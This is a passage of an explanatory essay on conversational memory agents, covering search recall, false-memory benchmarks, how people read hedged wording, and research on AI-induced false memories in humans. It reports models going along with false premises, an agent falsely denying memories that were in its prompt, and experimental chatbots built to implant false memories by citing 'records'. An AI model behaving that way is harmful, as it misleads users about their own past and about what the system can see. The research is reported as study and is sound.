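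Searching again helps, but the same odd wording or lost detail tends to defeat both searches. If a second search were independent of the first, it would also find 70% of what remained, and the probability that the conversation took place would fall from 55% to 26%. If further searches recover only 40% of what the first one missed, about the middle of the range for MemR³, the probability falls to 42%. Deletion raises the probability. If one real conversation in ten is no longer in the store, the probability after a single empty search is 60%, and further searching cannot find the deleted conversations.

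The right reply also depends on how the subject came up. When a user asks, "Did I ever mention a brother?", they may not know, and the probability that they did might be 20% before the search. After an empty search it is 7%, so "I don't think so, at least not in the chats I can search" is reasonable. When the user is sure they mentioned one, the agent should take their word as evidence. It can decline to confirm the claim without denying it, and should ask for help, for instance with "I can't find that in our saved chats. Roughly when was it?"

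### Agreeing to memories that aren't there

The calculation assumes that a search for something nobody discussed returns nothing, but many systems return something anyway. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved many notes for questions unrelated to anything in the store, though most of the notes had low similarity to the question. Unless the software treats such weak matches as an empty result, they will often reach the model, which could then use them to "recall" a conversation that never happened.

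The benchmark tests this with 200 questions about false memories. A language model changed real memories into plausible variants and wrote questions that assume the variants are true. Another model then scored each reply from 0, for going along with the false memory, to 100, for fully resisting it.

| Model | Without memory | With memory, across four systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
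| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |

These models are old now, and GPT-4o mini's fall was large partly because it started high. The other three models often went along with false memories even without a memory system. An agent with no memory can also score well without judging whether a memory is real, if it answers every question by saying it can't see past chats. Still, all four models resisted false memories less with every memory system than without one, even though access to the true record should have made the false versions easier to reject.

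A near match may be part of the reason. If the store contains a trip to Porto and the user asks about "our chat about my trip to Lisbon", the search returns a real trip with real dates, and the model will mistake it for the Lisbon trip if it overlooks one word. Hu and colleagues also found that, after they adjusted for length, the models gave more than twice as much attention to the retrieved notes as to the question. Attention here measures how strongly parts of the prompt affect the model's processing, and it's an imperfect guide to what causes an answer.

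Asking the model to check whether the retrieved notes are relevant helped only somewhat. With GPT-4o mini, the more effective methods raised scores on the whole benchmark by up to 20%, but some of them lowered scores on LoCoMo, which tests ordinary recall, by up to 8.5%. The agent might do better by comparing each part of the user's claim with the note and mentioning any difference, as in "I have a chat about a trip to Porto in May. Is that the one you mean?"

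All 200 questions are about memories that are false, so an agent that denied everything would get a perfect score. HaluMem's questions about facts the user never mentioned are more informative because they are mixed with questions the agent should be able to answer. *OmniMemBench* shows that a system can do well on one kind of question and badly on the other. A system that kept only the latest part of each history scored 0.958 on questions it should decline and 0.078 on questions about single facts. The simplest search-based system scored 0.488 on the first kind and 0.976 on the second.

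### Conversations the agent can't see or doesn't acknowledge

Some users refer to earlier conversations that an agent can't search. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports examples from 2023 and 2024, when the assistant it studied ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and had no memory of other sessions. The researchers screened 11,429 conversations involving Python and identified 450 in which a user seemed to expect something the assistant couldn't do. In eight of these, the user expected it to remember an earlier session. That figure doesn't show how often this happens with agents that have memory.

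One user asked the assistant to repeat an instruction from an earlier session, and it said it kept nothing between sessions. Another asked it to redo "the previous programming problem", and it asked for details without mentioning that it couldn't see the problem. A third said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to continue, as if it knew where they had stopped.

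These users were probably right that the earlier conversations had happened. An agent that can't search the past has $r=0$, so its lack of a record is no evidence, and the formula leaves the probability at its starting value, 80% in the example. The first reply was the best of the three because it described what the assistant could access without denying that the conversation had happened. The same reply would suit a current agent whose user has turned memory off.

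A false denial can also occur when the search has worked. The clearest documented case is a single anecdote from August 2026. A developer who had built an agent with long-term memory told it about finishing a course on AI safety and mentioned the course again six days later. The agent replied that this was news to it and that it had no memory of earlier conversations. According to the developer's logs, the original sentence was already in the agent's prompt, in a block of retrieved memories that marked it as part of a past conversation. About twenty hours later, the same agent brought up its retrieved memories unprompted and treated them as past discussions with the developer.

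The developer searched for certain phrases in 88 logged calls that contained memories and found no other denial of this kind. The search may have missed denials worded differently, and one case from one home-made system can't establish a rate. The cause is unclear. The model may have overlooked the memory block at the end of a long prompt, or it may not have treated text supplied by software as something it remembered. It may also have used a stock sentence, especially since the developer had said they weren't sure whether the model already knew.

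Whatever the cause, ordinary software could catch this error. The program that builds the prompt can check whether it included any memories. If it did, and the reply contains a claim to have no memory of past conversations, the program can have the model reread the memories and write a new reply before the user sees the first one.

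## How people read hedged and flat claims about the past

When an agent says, "I think you said your sister was moving to Lisbon," the hedge is useful only if it leaves the user about as doubtful as the evidence warrants. If users overlook "I think", it has no effect, and if they take it to mean "I'm guessing", they may dismiss a claim that is probably right.

### What readers conclude from an AI's wording

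*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and their readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The participants couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers had calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

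In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the model's usual style. The table gives the AUROC for each model's own confidence and for its readers' confidence.

| Model | Questions | The model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the models had useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

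For the other 179 participants, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Participants' confidence in the answers rose clearly with each step, whichever model had written the text. But the researchers had spread the three phrases evenly over the questions regardless of the model's real confidence, so the phrases carried no information about it. "I am not sure" made participants doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

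Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence without making them better at spotting mistakes, which is a reason to keep a doubtful recollection short. "I think your sister was moving to Lisbon, around the time you were repainting the kitchen" may well convince more people than the claim about Lisbon alone, although the detail about the kitchen is no evidence of where the sister was moving.

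To estimate the effect of honest hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports matching wording to confidence, though no participant had used an agent that hedged consistently.

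Better-matched hedges didn't improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model would have been right in 39%. They could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know enough physics or history to correct it. A user who reads "I'm not sure whether your sister moved" usually knows whether she did. Hedges could therefore be more useful in claims about past conversations than in answers to exam questions, but that is a guess from experiments on other material.

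Hedges may also work better in the first person. For the 2024 paper *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree with the engine less often and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. If this carries over to memory, "I think you said" should work better than "there seems to have been some mention of".

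*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) includes a review passage that separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. It concludes that hedged language can change reliance, and that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim poorly. If an agent hedges a claim about a past conversation, linking to a vague old note could therefore undo some of the caution the hedge produced.

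### One phrase, many numbers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led their office, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, as Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

Ordinary readers also differ, even when they are given definitions of the words. Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied how people in 24 countries read the probability terms in the UN climate panel's reports. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing a numerical range beside each term helped.

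Small changes in wording can greatly affect what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it was introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure" | 92% |

A designer could easily put the last three phrases on the same step of a scale, and a model that varies its phrasing for style would use them interchangeably. Steyvers and colleagues point out that the study used a simulated trivia task without real model output, so the exact percentages probably won't hold elsewhere. The order of the phrases may not hold either, since "quite" is weaker in British English than in American.

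This makes a fixed scale of phrases less exact than it looks. Suppose an agent uses "probably" only for claims that turn out right 75% of the time. If half its users take the word to mean 60% and the other half 90%, the average reading is correct, but every user is off by 15 points. Training the model on calibration wouldn't fix that, because the error is in how users read the word.

A scale can still work if its steps are few, far apart, and tested on readers. Where a mistake could do harm, as with an allergy, the agent could state the evidence itself, such as "I have a note about this, but not your exact words." That statement is true or false in a way that "probably" is not, and users can decide how much to trust the note, though they may disagree about that too. These studies used exam questions, trivia, medical questions, and reports on the climate and on foreign armies, but no claims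 about a reader's own past.

### When the reader was there

If an agent says "your sister lives in Lisbon now" and she lives in Leeds, the user can correct it at once. The user will find it harder to dispute "you told me in March that she had signed a lease", because they may have forgotten the chat and the agent seems to have records.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how far a written summary can change what people remember seeing. Participants watched a short animated film in which a red car comes to a junction and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary generated with ChatGPT, which the researchers had edited to name the wrong sign for some participants. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions. Adrien (2026), in *ChatGPT peut modifier vos souvenirs*,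 adds that they were told to answer from their memory of the film, not the summary.

Among the 328 people in the analysis, those who had read about the right sign picked it 83.6% of the time, while those who had read about the wrong sign picked the right one only 44.8% of the time. They still remembered the film in general. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 96.6% of answers to a question about whether it was day or night were correct.

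The comparison is between an accurate and a misleading text, so the gap includes the help from one as well as the harm from the other. A rough model can separate them. Let a share $x$ of people go along with the summary, and let the rest answer from memory with accuracy $a$. Then

$$x+(1-x)\,a=0.836,\qquad (1-x)\,a=0.448$$

which gives $x\approx0.39$ and $a\approx0.73$. On this model, people who read nothing would have scored about 73%. The false detail cost 28 points, and the true one added 10. Not all of the 39% need have had a changed memory, because some may simply have forgotten the sign and taken the text's word for it. A user who has forgotten a chat from March is in much the same position.

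Sim and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 20 summaries of the films, and 19 left out the collision. But the memory test used an error the researchers had planted, so it doesn't show what effect the models' own mistakes would have had. A road sign in a film is also a minor detail, and people are probably harder to mislead about something like whether their sister emigrated.

When the summary named the right sign, people agreed with it 83.6% of the time, and when it named the wrong one, they still agreed 55.2% of the time. Agreement was only about 1.5 times as likely when the summary was right, so it would raise a 50% chance that the summary was right to 60%. By the rough model, an answer from someone who had read no summary would raise that chance to 73%. So if an agent asks a user to confirm a memory with "You said she signed a lease in March, right?", a "yes" is only weak evidence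 that the memory is right. If the agent then saves the lease as a stated fact, it may attribute its own error to the user.

An open question avoids much of this. "What did your sister decide about moving?" doesn't suggest an answer, and the agent can compare the reply with its note afterwards. Research on eyewitnesses suggests the same. In 1974 Loftus and Palmer found that people who heard that two cars had "smashed" into each other estimated higher speeds than people who heard milder verbs. SmarterArticles also describes experiments from 1978, with 1,242 participants, in which misleading information did more damage when it came just before the test than right after the event. An agent that includes a doubtful detail in its question likewise presents it just before the user answers.

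### False details in conversation

Chatbots can plant false details in conversation as well as in summaries. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a film of an armed robbery. A control group got no misleading questions. The others answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, through a written survey, a scripted chatbot or a language-model chatbot that endorsed wrong answers. One misleading question was about a security camera near where the robbers had parked their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

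Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reports that the language-model chatbot produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the written questions, and that these memories persisted a week later. Some of the chatbot's replies told people that their answer "does not coincide with the records we have". The experimenters designed this behaviour deliberately, but an agent that trusts an inaccurate note could do the same by mistake, telling a user who remembers correctly that its records differ.

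*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment from the same circle of researchers, gave 180 people an article to read. They then read an honest or misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. According to Hedrih's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026), the misleading chatbot increased false memories and reduced correct ones, while the misleading summary had no significant effect.

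The apparent conflict with the road-sign result may not be real, because the experiment had only about 36 people in each of its five conditions and could easily have missed an effect that a sample of 328 would show. Its participants had also read an article instead of watching a film. In both chatbot studies, conversation had an advantage over plain text, and a memory agent makes its claims in conversation.

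Some users invite suggestions from an AI. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (2026), Zhou, Gong and colleagues had people write down what they remembered of a robbery film with GPT's help, and some asked it for details they had missed and treated it as a memory coach. Other people need such help every day. IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, describes Memoro and MemPal, two systems from Pattie Maes's group at MIT that record parts of daily life so people can ask about them later. Maes became interested partly because her mother would forget who had visited the day before. People with memory problems like these have the most use for a memory agent, but they are also the least likely to catch its mistakes.

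### Whether a warning protects people

General warnings about the source have done little to keep people from being misled. Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a human transcriber had. The false sign in the summary misled both groups about equally, and Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people who trusted AI less or knew more about it were no less likely to be misled.

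Labels on AI-altered pictures also failed to prevent false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same ones or AI-altered versions labeled as such. Those who saw the altered versions had more false recollections. The effect was strongest when AI had turned the edited photographs into videos. People who saw these had 2.05 times as many false recollections as the control group and were more confident in them.

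A hedge such as "the sign may have been a yield sign" can show readers which sentence to doubt, which a label such as "written by AI" doesn't do. Neither experiment included a hedge, so the results are much stronger evidence against a standing notice that "memory can make mistakes" than against a hedge such as "I think you said". Adding hedged summaries to the road-sign experiment would be easy and would test the wording view more directly than any study of trivia.

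Giving people something to do works better. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or partly false. The false details impaired memory, but either looking for errors in the report or watching the officer's body-camera footage reduced the harm. The article calls these safeguards "largely effective", while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes "partial protection".

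The footage corresponds to the original March message, and the search for errors resembles a request to check a saved note. Both checks take effort, though, and the participants had a task to complete. Few people planning Christmas will check an agent's sentence about their sister for mistakes.

### What hedging costs the reader

A hedge that lowers belief in wrong claims also lowers belief in right ones, and an agent can't hedge only the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time. The model's confidence is well calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.71, which is typical in the literature on factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its valid ones.

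An agent could hedge these answers instead of withholding them. Out of 100 recollection claims, it would hedge about 39 of the 75 right ones and at least 20 of the 25 wrong ones, so roughly two-thirds of its hedged claims would be right. A user who disregarded every claim that began with "I think you said" would lose more than half of the agent's correct recollections. A user who ignored the phrase would accept all 100 claims, a quarter of them wrong. The hedge would help only users who understood that the claim was about twice as likely to be right as wrong, and the evidence on probability words suggests that many people won't read it that way.

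These figures apply to hedges based on the model's own confidence. An agent that instead hedges when it lacks the original message may need fewer hedges for the same protection.

Tedium and habit are harder to measure because they build up over months. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments judged 40 answers in one sitting and paid close attention to phrases that meant nothing. People who use an agent every day find out whether its memories are correct. If "I may be mixing this up" comes before a dozen correct memories about films and restaurants, most of them will probably stop reading it, even when the subject is penicillin. That is a reason to leave trivial memories unhedged or unmentioned.

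Some hedges hurt even readers who understand them correctly. Someone who spent an evening talking to the agent about their father's funeral could be upset to read "I think you mentioned that your father died." An agent with only a vague note can avoid this by letting the user bring up their father first.
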